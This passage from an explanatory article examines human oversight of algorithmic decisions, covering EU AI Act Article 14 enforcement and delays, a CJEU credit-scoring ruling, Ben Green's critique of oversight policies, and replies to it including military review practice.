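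National regulators will check compliance. They can demand documents and fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Users of a high-risk system must also keep any logs under their control for at least six months.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed in 2026 to move the start to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and toys. There is no record yet of how regulators will judge whether oversight is effective.

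The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It also leaves out some civilian uses that resemble those it covers. A bank that uses software to assess loan applications will have to comply with Article 14, but software that flags an account for suspected fraud is generally not high-risk under the Act.

European data-protection law gives people a qualified right not to be subject to important decisions based solely on automated processing. In December 2023, the EU's highest court considered a German company that calculated credit scores for banks. It ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The court looked at what determined the outcome as well as who had the right to determine it, so a bank might not avoid the rule just by having an employee sign each refusal.

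### Whether oversight rules can make things worse

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argues that requirements like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies and found that most were written on the assumption that people could catch a machine's mistakes, which research gave little support for. According to Green, the policies therefore create a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a flawed or contested system because a person will supervise it, and when the system fails, that person gets the blame instead of the officials who bought it.

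In a 2016 Wisconsin case, a defendant challenged a judge's use of a commercial formula that estimated the risk of reoffending. The formula was secret, so neither the judge nor the defendant could examine it. The state's supreme court still allowed such scores in sentencing, with written warnings about their limits, partly because the judge remained free to disregard the scores.

Before adopting a system, an agency would have to show, under Green's proposal, that using an algorithm is appropriate at all and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve.

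One reply is that some oversight is better than none, because agencies under pressure will automate anyway. That is true if the alternative is the same system without a person, but not if the promise of human oversight persuades a court or legislature to accept the system. American officials assure critics of military AI that a human always decides, so Green's argument plausibly applies to weapons too, although the policies in the study concerned civilian government.

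Another reply is that oversight fails because it is badly designed. The West Point cadets gave way to wrong advice less than half as often as civilians did, and Article 14 names automation bias as a problem to address. Green could accept this, since the proposal demands evidence from reviewers under realistic conditions. Article 14, however, does not expressly require a company to show by experiment that its overseers catch errors.

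People may also have reasons other than accuracy to want a human decision. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list other roles for the human, such as giving reasons, treating the person affected with dignity, and accepting responsibility, but they criticise lawmakers who "slap a human in" without deciding what the human is for. A loan officer who can only read out the score mostly takes complaints, while one who can hear an applicant's explanation and change the result serves a purpose even if the software is usually right.

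Green's remedy could also fail, because an institution's review can become as much of a formality as a person's. Directive 3000.09 already requires senior officials to review some weapons before anyone uses them, but they do so in secret and may waive the review. Full public approval is hardly possible for a classified weapon, but congressional committees could stand in for the public if they received evidence along with the assurance. An army could produce that evidence in an ordinary exercise by mixing wrong recommendations with right ones, as Skitka did with the students, and counting how many of the wrong ones the officers reject.
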